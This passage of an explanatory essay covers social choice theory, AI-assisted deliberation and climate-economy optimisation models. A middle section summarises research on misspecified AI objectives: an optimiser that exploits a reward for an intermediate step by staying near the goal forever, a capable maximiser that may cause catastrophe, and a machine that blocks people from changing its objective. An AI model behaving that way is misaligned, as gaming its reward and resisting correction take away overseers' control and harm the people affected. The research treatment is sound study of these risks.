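Ana and Carla prefer all grain to the mixed plan. Ana and Ben prefer the mixed plan to all cotton. Ben and Carla prefer all cotton to all grain. Every plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and the Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785. No objective function can represent these majorities, because all grain would have to score higher than the mixed plan, the mixed plan higher than all cotton, and all cotton higher than all grain.

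If the residents vote on two plans and then vote between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order decides the result. All cotton wins if the first vote is between all grain and the mixed plan, and all grain wins if the first vote is between the mixed plan and all cotton.

Majority cycles cannot arise when plans lie along a single line and everyone prefers plans closer to their favourite. Both conditions held when the hundred residents voted earlier on plans that ranged from less cotton to more. Carla does not meet the second condition because she prefers either extreme to the middle. Plans for a whole economy differ in thousands of ways, so there is little reason to expect them to lie along one line.

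The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other voting rule could do better. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he considered rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and return one collective ranking. Arrow proved that with three or more options, and any finite number of voters above one, no rule can meet all of these conditions, given here in their later, standard form:

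- The rule returns a consistent ranking, without cycles, whatever rankings the voters hold.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose every preference becomes the collective preference.

Majority voting fails the condition on consistency. Giving points for each place in a voter's ranking avoids cycles but fails the condition about pairs. Suppose three voters rank all grain first, the mixed plan second and all cotton last, while two rank the mixed plan first, all cotton second and all grain last. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the mixed plan beats all grain by 7 to 6. If the two voters then decide that all cotton is the worst option, all grain moves up to second place on their ballots and wins by 8 to 7, even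 though no voter has changed their mind about whether all grain is better than the mixed plan.

Democracies can make decisions despite Arrow's theorem. A legislature can pass next year's budget without ranking every possible budget, and it can revise its decision later. But an optimiser needs consistent scores for all the plans it compares, which votes cannot reliably provide.

### Adding up people's welfare

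Arrow's rules use only each person's ranking of the options. A planner who knew how much each person gained or lost could add up those amounts instead. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support this method.

Harsanyi assumed that each person chooses consistently among gambles. Each outcome can then be given a number, called its utility, such that the person always chooses the gamble with the highest average utility. He assumed the same consistency of society, and also that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, society must rank the options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

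The theorem does not specify the weights, and utilities have no natural unit. Suppose Ana's utility is 10 under the mixed plan and 6 under all cotton, while Carla's is 4 and 7. The mixed plan has the higher total, 14 to 13. Doubling both of Carla's numbers would not change any choice she would make, but it would put all cotton ahead, 20 to 18. To choose between the two scales, a planner has to judge how much Carla's gain matters compared with Ana's loss, and no record of their choices can settle that.

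Putting people's preferences on a common scale, with each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, treats a resident with a mild interest in crops as if the harvest mattered as much to her as to someone who might starve. Climate economists also face the problem of comparing people's welfare when they choose weights for rich and poor countries, or for people living now and a century from now.

Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 to the assumption about society's choices. Suppose there is one dose of medicine for two equally sick patients, and society has no preference about which patient receives it. Harsanyi's conditions then require society to have no preference between giving the dose to one of them outright and tossing a coin. Many people think tossing a coin is fairer because it gives both patients a chance.

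People may also misreport what they feel. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on AI systems that help groups find agreement, warns that participants could gain influence under a summing rule by exaggerating how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings limit this exaggeration but bring back Arrow's problem.

### Leaving it to the planners

If neither votes nor sums produce a clear answer, experts could choose the weights. Alec Nove, an economist who studied the Soviet Union, called the values built into such choices "planners' preferences". Shalizi doubts that planners could have real preferences about every kind of good in every place at every date. A single planner would have to make up most of the weights or use some arbitrary rule. A committee could share the work, but its members would also have to reconcile their judgements. A dictator would be no better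 placed, because a dictator's attention is limited too.

Shalizi argues that if citizens voted on a summary of the plan and left the details to experts, the experts' decisions would be just as much a choice of values as the vote. Suppose the valley votes for 60 grain and 20 cotton. The planners must still decide whose fields will grow the cotton, who waits for water in a dry week, and whether the grain should be a coarse variety that stores well or a fine one that tastes better. The plan scores 180 whatever they decide, so they can't use the formula to choose. They have to use their own judgement, much as people do when they design a formula for ranking transplant patients.

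Legislatures also leave details to officials. But farmers can still choose which varieties of grain to grow if a law on water rights doesn't cover them, whereas a complete plan has to include every such decision.

### Deciding without a common unit

Votes, sums and expert judgement were all ways of producing a single score. Neurath, the advocate of moneyless planning, thought that planners could and should manage without one. His example was a choice between using more coal and using more human labour. The answer depends partly on whether people expect water or solar power to replace coal and how much they fear leaving later generations without heat. Engineers can calculate how much coal and labour each plan uses, but Neurath saw no unit that could combine those amounts with these moral and political concerns. He thought people had to compare the plans as wholes.

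This is a form of value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values which cannot all be reduced to one scale. The philosopher John O'Neill developed Neurath's argument in books including *The Market* (1998). O'Neill rejects the idea that a decision is rational only if a rule could have produced it mechanically. People can give reasons, listen to objections and reach a judgement without first agreeing on a unit. With Joan Martinez-Alier and Giuseppe Munda, he defended weak comparability, under which one piece of land may be the better wetland and another the better farm, even if neither is better overall.

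In *Beyond Capitalism* (2025), a two-part essay in New Left Review, the economic historian Aaron Benanav argues for an economy run on several criteria. He thinks capitalism subordinates other goals to profit, and that socialists would repeat the mistake if they replaced profit with another quantity to maximise. He wants democratic institutions to weigh efficiency against goals such as sustainability and good work when they decide what to invest in.

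Satisficing, the alternative that Daniel O'Neill and colleagues propose, means accepting any option that is good enough on every count. If the valley needs at least 50 grain and 15 cotton, many plans will do, and the residents can choose among them for other reasons. But somebody still has to set the thresholds. Thresholds of 60 grain and 25 cotton would require 135 units of water, but the residents have only 120, so they would have to decide which need comes first.

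Economists often reply that every choice implies a trade-off, whether or not anyone writes it down. A government that spends 10 million on rail safety to save one life, but refuses to spend 1 million on a road barrier that would also save one, is treating the two lives very differently. Explicit weights would expose this waste, since the same 10 million spent on ten such barriers, if they were available, would save nine more people.

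This argument is strong when both projects produce the same thing, and a pluralist can accept it, because comparing lives with lives requires no common unit for lives and wetlands. It is weaker when the projects produce different things. If the residents of a valley choose 60 units of grain and 20 of cotton, they show only that they value a unit of cotton at between one and three times a unit of grain. That range can be inferred only after they have chosen, so it could not have guided their choice. People have to make trade-offs, but that does not mean they already have weights for an optimiser to use.

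### Plans that no other plan beats

An optimiser can still help people who disagree about the weights. It can find the Pareto frontier, which is the set of all feasible plans that cannot be improved on one criterion without doing worse on another.

If only the amounts of grain and cotton matter, a plan for 50 units of grain and 20 of cotton can be improved, because the valley could grow 10 more units of grain without growing less cotton. The frontier runs from all grain to the mixed plan and on to all cotton. Between all grain and the mixed plan, each extra unit of cotton means giving up 1 unit of grain. Beyond the mixed plan, it means giving up 3, because water becomes the tighter limit. These figures could be useful to residents in an argument, and residents can calculate them without agreeing on how to weight grain against cotton.

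The residents cannot use the frontier to choose between unbeaten plans, and it rules out fewer plans as they add criteria. Suppose some of them value idle land as a home for wildlife. The plan for 50 grain and 20 cotton leaves 10 units of land idle, so the mixed plan no longer beats it. Every feasible plan is now unbeaten, including growing nothing, because any extra crop takes land from wildlife. If the criteria are the welfare of different people, a plan that gives everything to one person can be unbeaten too, since helping anyone else would make that person worse off.

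### When the objective omits something

A planner who chooses an objective will almost certainly leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how much harm this can do. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources limit how much they can have. A machine receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and keeps changing the world to raise its score.

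The theorem also assumes that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. If so, maximising any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This can happen even if the machine is neither hostile nor badly programmed, because it takes resources away from whatever does not count towards its score. The exchange may be worthwhile at first, but further gains matter less as the losses become more serious.

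Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and wants the highest total of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the website maximises only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero. It ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is limited because diversity and well-being stop at zero, whereas the theorem's much larger losses can occur only if something the designer values can keep getting worse.

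One proposed remedy is to require the machine to leave every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This is hard to enforce when nobody can list what the designers forgot. Another is to revise the objective regularly, each time including the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. This works only if the machine does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not prevent them from changing its objective. If a planner could combine both remedies, updating the objective while holding everything outside it constant, they would eventually reach the best outcome.

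A proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal, can fail for reasons other than omission. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to collapse once officials rely on them for control. People now use Goodhart's law to mean that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The weight of grain is a reasonable guide to the amount of food, but if the valley's planner pays farmers by weight, some may deliver their grain damp to make it heavier.

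A small error in the objective can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines the error of rewarding a useful step as if it were part of the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 100 points but is followed by an average wait of 1,000 turns before the next attempt. If the designer also gives 5 points a turn for being one step away from the goal, the machine scores far more by staying there forever. Similarly, a planner who valued stored water for its own sake could fill the reservoirs and leave the fields dry.

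Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the worry to objectives that a machine learns from people's choices. They assume that nearly all the outcomes a powerful system could bring about are close to worthless to people, and that the present world is much better. They prove that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed score for outcomes will then tend to cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A system acting at random would be safe, because doing that much damage takes skill. They also prove that limiting the system's capability by the right amount can avert catastrophe and produce something valuable. Their result depends heavily on the premise that most outcomes are nearly worthless, which is plausible for a machine that could rearrange the world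 but not for one that chooses between grain and cotton.

### Learning a rule that people vote for

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have tried to learn objectives from people on a much smaller scale. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to divide money in a way that players would vote for. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three all received the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule then determined how it was shared among the players.

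The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last round for real money.

The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of the vote against equal shares for everyone, and 60.8 per cent against returns in proportion to the coins each player put in. The closest rival paid players according to the share of their own coins that they contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did as well as a rich player who gave everything. The AI's rule was similar, except that it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It won 54.5 per cent of the vote against this rival overall,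 but there was no reliable difference when the starting amounts were most unequal. It also won 63.3 per cent against rules run by 61 former players, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won.

Votes gave the system a measurable goal without requiring anyone to define fairness. But the researchers chose majority support as the goal, and they compared only two rules at a time, so majority preferences could not form a cycle. The players were also four strangers playing for small sums and, unlike a society, they did not have to decide who would control the rule.

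A later game used total earnings as the objective, but players preferred a rule that earned them slightly less. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), an AI planner handed out resources from a common pool. Four players chose how much to return, and whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent. If they kept too much, the pool ran out.

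The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) reports that under equal shares, only 5 per cent of games lasted to the end with all four players still active. When players instead received shares in proportion to what they had returned, those who fell behind had less to return next time, and no game finished with all four still active. The AI planner produced a surplus about 150 per cent greater than the best of these simple rules did. It shared more equally when the pool was full and excluded players who returned nothing, usually for only a few rounds.

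The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour and that they could explain to the players. In a direct comparison, a retrained version of the AI planner produced more total surplus than the simple rule, but also more inequality. The players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. So the objective had left out things the players valued, though here the omission did little harm and the researchers found it by asking them.

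### AI mediators and delegates

Players in these games could choose only how much to give and which rule to prefer, but language models can work with opinions that people write in their own words. The best-known example is DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited most of them through an online platform and used a demographically representative sample only for a virtual citizens' assembly.

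Participants, usually in groups of five, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote a revised version.

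In a separate comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56 per cent to 44. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a cash incentive, and they could not revise their statements after criticism, so the result is weak evidence about professional mediators. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. Their views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the system represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size at first, but gave minorities too much weight after the round of criticism.

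Some critics object to maximising agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's 2025 argument that it may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to work out what they think. Palomo Hernández argued in the same year that the training data, the target and the method of combining opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Using AI may also discourage participation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. The participants did not see what an AI mediator produces, so a good experience with one might change their minds.

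Mediation still takes up people's time. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website, described in *Habermolt*, where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, writes opinions and ranks possible group statements. Users can correct anything their agent has submitted. By the time of the paper, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

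Agents that worked only from their notes wrote more similar opinions than agents that had just interviewed their users about the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The interview group produced only 33 opinions, and people can agree, but the pattern suggests that the opinions partly reflected the language models' habits instead of the users' views. An optimiser that relied on such agents could find agreement that did not exist among the people.

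Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using language models as judges. No method was best at both representing all the agents and giving a policymaker something definite to act on. This is again a Pareto frontier, and someone has to choose a point on it. A vague statement that everybody accepts also leaves more for officials to decide.

### The weights in a market price

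Markets contain weights too, although nobody writes them down. If a household with an income of 1,000 would pay 6 for a sack of grain to feed its horses, and a family with an income of 10 would pay 5 to feed its children, the horses get the grain. Yet the family is offering half its income and the household less than 1 per cent. Shalizi notes that careful economists speak of "effective" demand, meaning demand backed by money, and writes that at the extreme people starve because it is more "efficient" to help rich people eat more. He regards counting demand this way as much a choice of values as giving planners an objective function.

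Defenders of markets can answer that buyers and sellers need not agree on how to rank possible harvests. Ana can buy grain and Carla can invest in cotton while each thinks the other is mistaken. A government can also change the weights without deciding who should eat what. If it taxes the rich household and gives the family another 20, the family can easily outbid the household for food that would have gone to the horses.

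But this defence depends on the government making the transfer, and the market cannot determine how large it should be. Shalizi concludes that markets would reflect people's needs much better if everyone had roughly similar amounts to spend. He sees a strong case for combining markets with an equal distribution of money, but little political prospect of getting both.

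## Climate models that compute a global optimum

Climate economists have spent more than thirty years quantifying judgements of this kind. They build integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate in one set of equations to compare emission paths. Some of these models search for the path with the highest score for the whole world. Their results are only advisory, but these models are the closest thing in use to an optimiser for a global resource.

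The best known of these models is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, developed it around 1990 and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this line of work. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents the latest version, DICE-2023. The United States and other governments have used DICE to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, valued in today's money.

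### From output to a carbon price

DICE treats the world as a single economy that produces a single good. People can consume the good, invest it or use it to cut emissions. The model moves forward in five-year steps.

At each step, the model first calculates output, *Q* = (1 − *B*)(1 − *D*) × *A* × *K*⁰·³ × *L*⁰·⁷, where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is productivity. *D* is the share of output that climate damage destroys, and *B* is the share spent on abatement.

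Output and land clearing cause carbon dioxide emissions. Emissions per unit of output fall by 1.5 per cent a year at first, even without climate policy. The control rate, *m*, is the share of emissions from both sources that people avoid. The rest build up in the air and trap heat. As total emissions grow, the land and oceans absorb a smaller share of them. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the world by 3 °C.

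Damage, as a share of output, grows with the square of warming: *D* = 0.003467 × *T*², where *T* is warming in °C since 1765. Warming of 3 °C therefore costs 3.1 per cent of output, and 4.5 °C costs 7 per cent.

Abatement becomes more expensive as the easy cuts run out. In 2020, *B* = 0.109 × *m*²·⁶, so eliminating half of emissions would have cost 1.8 per cent of output, and eliminating all of them 10.9 per cent. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that better technology will lower the cost of eliminating all emissions to 2.7 per cent of output by 2100.

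The objective function adds up the utility that everyone gets from consumption, now and in the future. An extra dollar adds less utility for a person who already consumes a lot, and a discount factor gives less weight to later utility. An algorithm adjusts saving and the control rate in every period until no change would raise the total.

Under the optimal plan, the cost of avoiding one more tonne of emissions equals the damage that tonne would do. That cost is the optimal carbon price. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) notes that this price should equal the social cost of carbon unless the control rate has reached one of its limits.

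The carbon price follows from the abatement formula. Total cost rises with the 2.6th power of the control rate, the share of emissions avoided, so the cost of avoiding the last tonne rises with the 1.6th power. When all emissions are avoided, that cost reaches the price of replacing all fossil fuels, which Barrage and Nordhaus put at $515 a tonne in 2050. Their best plan avoids 39 per cent of emissions in that year, which gives a carbon price of 515 × 0.39¹·⁶, or about $114 a tonne, close to the $115 they report.

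### Results of the latest version

Barrage and Nordhaus compare the best plan with three others. In one of these, the Paris plan, countries meet their 2030 pledges under the Paris Agreement and keep tightening them slowly.

| Plan | Warming in 2100 | Emissions avoided in 2050 | Carbon price in 2050 | Gain over current policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 3.6 °C | 10% | about $12 | – |
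| Paris, extended | about 3 °C | 27% | $63 | $85 trillion |
| Highest score | 2.6 °C | 39% | $115 | $120 trillion |
| Limit of 2 °C | 2 °C | 55% | $200 | $107 trillion |

The gains are present values of consumption, and $120 trillion is slightly less than one year of world output. The table omits a 1.5 °C limit on warming because Barrage and Nordhaus consider it infeasible. Emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years.

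The best plans have very similar scores. Choosing the 2 °C limit over the optimal plan costs about $12 trillion, or 0.2 per cent of the world's wealth as DICE measures it. Keeping current policies costs ten times as much. A government that trusted the model would therefore have a strong reason to change its current policies, but much less reason to seek the exact optimum.

These figures for new policies assume that every country takes part and applies the same carbon price. Barrage and Nordhaus call this assumption highly optimistic, partly because countries have an incentive to free ride. They estimate that the global average carbon price was only about $6 in 2022.

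### A hundred dollars in a century

Most climate damage lies decades ahead, while the costs of abatement start now, so the optimum depends heavily on the discount rate. Economists usually derive this rate from a growth forecast and two judgements. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, measures how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. The elasticity of marginal utility, φ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, the discount rate is approximately ρ + φ*g*.

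In his review of climate economics for the British government, published in 2006, Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1 per cent and φ at 1. In 2007 Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent and 2. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the two rates are:

- Stern: 0.1 + 1 × 2 = 2.1 per cent
- Nordhaus: 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5 per cent

Damage of $100 in a century is then worth about $12.50 today at Stern's rate (100/1.021¹⁰⁰) and about $0.47 at Nordhaus's (100/1.055¹⁰⁰). Stern would be willing to spend about 26 times as much to prevent the same damage.

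Much of this gap comes from the assumption about growth. After a century of 2 per cent growth, people are about seven times as rich. An extra dollar is then worth a seventh of its value today with Stern's elasticity, and about a fiftieth with Nordhaus's. If growth stopped, the $100 would be worth about $90 to Stern and $23 to Nordhaus.

Stern argued that people's welfare matters equally whenever they are born. He kept ρ, the discount rate on future welfare, slightly above zero only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. Nordhaus wanted the overall discount rate to match the returns that people earn on other investments. If $12.50 earns 5.5 per cent a year for a century, it grows to about $2,600. Spending $12.50 now to prevent $100 of damage in a century would therefore leave future people much worse off than investing it.

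Nordhaus's argument works if somebody invests the money and later pays it to the people climate change has harmed. No institution is set up to do this. Market returns also reflect the choices of people who have money to save today, and the unborn have no say in them. But a government that ignores returns altogether may pay for a weak climate project when a school or a vaccine programme would do more for the same future people.

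DICE now uses a lower discount rate than Nordhaus did in 2007. An earlier version of the latest study, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2023), set ρ at 1 per cent and φ at 1.5 to reflect the fall in market interest rates, which gave an average discount rate of 3.9 per cent over the century. In the published version, Barrage and Nordhaus start with a safe return of 2 per cent and add half of the usual 5 per cent premium for risky investments, because they assume that climate projects share about half of the economy's general risk. The resulting rate is 4.5 per cent in the near term and lower later. They admit that the evidence for the risk adjustment is thin.

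In one model, the social cost of carbon in 2020 is $32 a tonne at a discount rate of 5 per cent, $87 at 3 per cent, $176 at 2 per cent and $485 at 1 per cent. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, which uses a separate model, estimates $185 with a near-term rate of 2 per cent. Different models can therefore produce similar estimates when their users choose the same rate.

American governments have used very different values for the social cost of carbon. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent, which lowered the official figure to between about $1 and $7 a tonne. The Biden administration raised it to $51. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of officials responsible for the figure and withdrew its estimates.

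### Damage at temperatures nobody has observed

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2013 that modellers could get almost any result they wanted by choosing suitable inputs. He especially criticised damage functions, which he thought had no basis in theory or data. He believed that the possibility of a catastrophe was the main reason to cut emissions sharply, but that the models offered almost nothing useful about catastrophes. He also argued that their precise results made people think economists knew more than they did.

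Two damage functions can both give small losses at today's temperatures but differ widely at higher ones. Suppose damage grew with the fourth power of warming instead of the square, and was still 3.1 per cent of output at 3 °C. At today's temperatures, both versions would give damage of around half a per cent of output or less, which is hard to detect among the other influences on an economy. At 6 °C, damage would be 12.5 per cent of output with the square and 50 per cent with the fourth power.

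Barrage and Nordhaus accept much of this. They call damage the "thorniest issue" in climate economics and warn against using their damage function above 4 °C, where evidence is very limited. Of their damage estimate of 3.1 per cent at 3 °C, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies, which mostly omit extreme weather, species loss and social unrest. Another point comes from a study of tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The last half point is their own judgement about what is missing.

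DICE's developers defend the model by arguing that governments cannot balance the costs of abatement against its benefits without some estimate of climate damage. Warming in their scenarios also stays between 1 and 4 °C for the first hundred years. They do not intend DICE to replicate the world, but a simple model can show clearly how consumption today trades off against consumption later.

This is a good defence of using DICE to see which assumptions matter. A minister who refuses to use any model still has to decide how much to spend on abatement, and may rely on the same guesses without stating them. But the defence does not justify treating 2.6 °C as an established fact. Pindyck's point about catastrophes also still holds, because a plan that looks best when damage rises smoothly might be a poor choice if there is a small chance of ruin.

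### Running DICE with other numbers

The Potsdam Institute's *An Economic Case for the UN Climate Targets* points out that the UN's climate science panel published its report on limiting warming to 1.5 °C on the day Nordhaus won the Nobel prize in 2018. Nordhaus's version of DICE at the time put optimal warming in 2100 at 3.5 °C, although the Paris Agreement had committed countries to staying well below 2 °C.

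In 2020, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues reran Nordhaus's model in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* to see whether the gap came from his method or his inputs. They corrected how the model turned emissions into warming and used a newer, higher estimate of damage. They also replaced Nordhaus's discounting with experts' survey answers on how to weigh the welfare of different generations.

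With all the updates applied, about three-quarters of the experts' views on discounting led to an optimum that met the 2 °C target, and about a third led to one that met 1.5 °C. The optimum had therefore moved by at least 1.5 °C for most of the experts, although the method was still cost-benefit analysis in DICE. Hänsel and colleagues concluded that this method does not inherently conflict with the UN targets.

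Other researchers changed only one part of DICE. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* used an older version with a different damage function and found support for the Paris target. *The mortality cost of carbon* added deaths from heat to DICE-2016. The social cost of carbon rose from $37 to $258 a tonne, and the best plan changed from gradual cuts to eliminating emissions by 2050. This shows the danger of leaving something people care about out of an objective. Researchers found the omission in a published model before any government had carried out its plan.

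Nordhaus's own optimum has moved in the same direction. The damage estimate in DICE-2023 is almost twice as high as in the 2016 version, and the optimum is now 2.6 °C of warming. Barrage and Nordhaus report that the 2 °C limit does better than current policies and passes their cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2 per cent, or if damage at 3 °C is 9 per cent of output. Some economists estimate damage that high.

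### Rich and poor regions in one objective

The discount rate sets the weight of future people, but a model with several regions, such as RICE, also needs weights for people alive at the same time. DICE, the model of which RICE is the regional version, doesn't need them because it has only one region, in which everyone consumes the world average. RICE50+, a larger related model, has 57 regions but still a single objective, as *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

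Suppose there are two regions, with incomes of $50,000 and $5,000 a person, and that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. An extra dollar is then worth ten times as much to someone in the poorer region. A planner who weighted everybody equally and could move money freely would keep transferring it until incomes were the same. The optimal plan would mostly redistribute the world's income, and climate policy would be a small part of it.

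Modellers who want to avoid this result usually use Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. They weight each region's utility by the inverse of how much an extra dollar adds to utility there. In the example, a rich person's welfare counts ten times as much as a poor person's. This cancels the difference in the value of a dollar, so moving a dollar between the regions leaves the weighted total unchanged and the optimum includes no transfers. With the elasticity of 1.5 from the 2023 version of DICE, the rich person's welfare would count about 32 times as much.

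Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, gives three reasons why modellers chose this method. Negishi had proved that a weighted sum of this kind can reproduce the outcome of a competitive market. Large transfers between countries seemed politically unrealistic. The weights also lead to the same carbon price everywhere, which achieves any given cut in emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

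Suppose a measure costs each person in the rich region $100 and prevents $60 of damage to each person in the poor region, with equal numbers in both. A planner using Negishi weights would reject it because 60 is less than 100. A planner using equal weights would accept it because the $60 is worth six times as much to the poor as the $100 is to the rich. If the poor instead paid $60 to save the rich $100, the Negishi planner would accept the measure and the equal-weights planner would reject it. Equal weights can therefore make climate policy stricter or laxer, depending on who pays and who benefits.

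Lang used RICE to find out which effect is larger. He ruled out transfers between countries and gave everyone equal weight. If all countries must have the same carbon price, the best price in 2025 is about 15 per cent higher than with Negishi weights. If prices can differ, rich countries pay more and poor countries less, and total emissions are 21 per cent lower. The uniform price is higher mainly because of Africa, which has the highest damage from additional warming and the fastest population growth. The best uniform price for Africa is more than twice the best uniform price for the United States.

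Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, divided each RICE region into richer and poorer people. They found that if climate damage falls mainly on the poor, this could change the best carbon price as much as the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus about discounting does.

Critics object both to the weights and to how modellers have presented them. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, writes that the weights freeze the present distribution of income between regions and that most users of the models have never heard of them. Lang adds that the method is inconsistent because modellers assume that a dollar is worth less to the richer people of the future, but ignore the same effect when comparing rich and poor people today.

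The modellers' best answer is that they describe what markets would do without endorsing it. Barrage and Nordhaus compare themselves to a marine biologist, who makes no moral judgement about whales eating minnows. This is reasonable for a forecast, but economists who recommend a carbon price to governments because it is "optimal" need a moral reason for the weights behind it. Political realism alone cannot justify Negishi weights, because a model can easily rule out transfers with an explicit constraint and still weight everyone's welfare equally, as Lang did.

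### A political cap and a market price

Some modellers no longer use DICE to find the best temperature. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* fixes a temperature target in advance and uses a modified DICE to find the cheapest way of meeting it. This leaves the choice of target, the most disputed judgement, to politics. Emissions trading is similar, except that a market rather than an algorithm finds the cheapest way to meet a politically chosen limit.

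Suppose that two firms each emit 100 tonnes, and a parliament caps their combined emissions at 140, so they must cut 60 tonnes between them. The first firm can switch fuels cheaply. Its cost of cutting one more tonne starts at zero and rises by €1 with each tonne it cuts. The second firm makes cement, and its cost also starts at zero but rises by €2 with each tonne. If both must cut 30 tonnes, the first spends €450 and the second €900, or €1,350 in total.

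The government instead gives each firm 70 permits, one per tonne, and lets them trade. The cement maker would pay up to €60 to avoid cutting its thirtieth tonne, while the other firm could cut an extra tonne for little more than €30. They trade until the last tonne cut costs each of them €40, which is also the permit price. The first firm then cuts 40 tonnes and the cement maker cuts 20. These cuts cost €800 and €400, which is €150 less in total than equal cuts. The first firm earns €400 by selling 10 permits to the cement maker, and both firms are better off than under equal cuts.

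An optimiser given both firms' cost curves would find the same plan. In the market, the government does not need the curves, but it still has to decide who gets the permits. If it gave all 140 to the first firm, the cuts would be the same, but the cement maker would pay €3,200 for 80 permits. With only two firms, either might also hold out for a better price, so real schemes need many traders.

The European Union has run the best-known scheme since 2005. It covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe, which produce about 40 per cent of the EU's emissions. The law requires these sectors to emit 62 per cent less in 2030 than in 2005. By 2024 they had cut their emissions by about half.

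The EU permit price has varied far more than any estimate of climate damage. In the trial period governments handed out more permits than firms needed, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. It spent much of the 2010s below €10, partly because a recession had reduced emissions. In 2019 the EU began to withdraw surplus permits. The price briefly passed €100 in 2023 and averaged about €65 in 2024. Firms could find the cheapest cuts under each cap by trading, but governments had to recognise for themselves that the cap was too loose, and tightening it took years of negotiation.

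Trading caused only part of the cut of about half since 2005, because subsidies for wind and solar power also reduced emissions. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the scheme had lowered the EU's total emissions by 3.8 per cent between 2008 and 2016, compared with having no carbon market. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues found that it led French manufacturers to cut emissions by 14 to 16 per cent, with no detectable loss of business or shift of pollution elsewhere. These effects are modest, and permits were mostly cheap during the period. But they were measured in a working carbon market, while DICE's $120 trillion is a model estimate.

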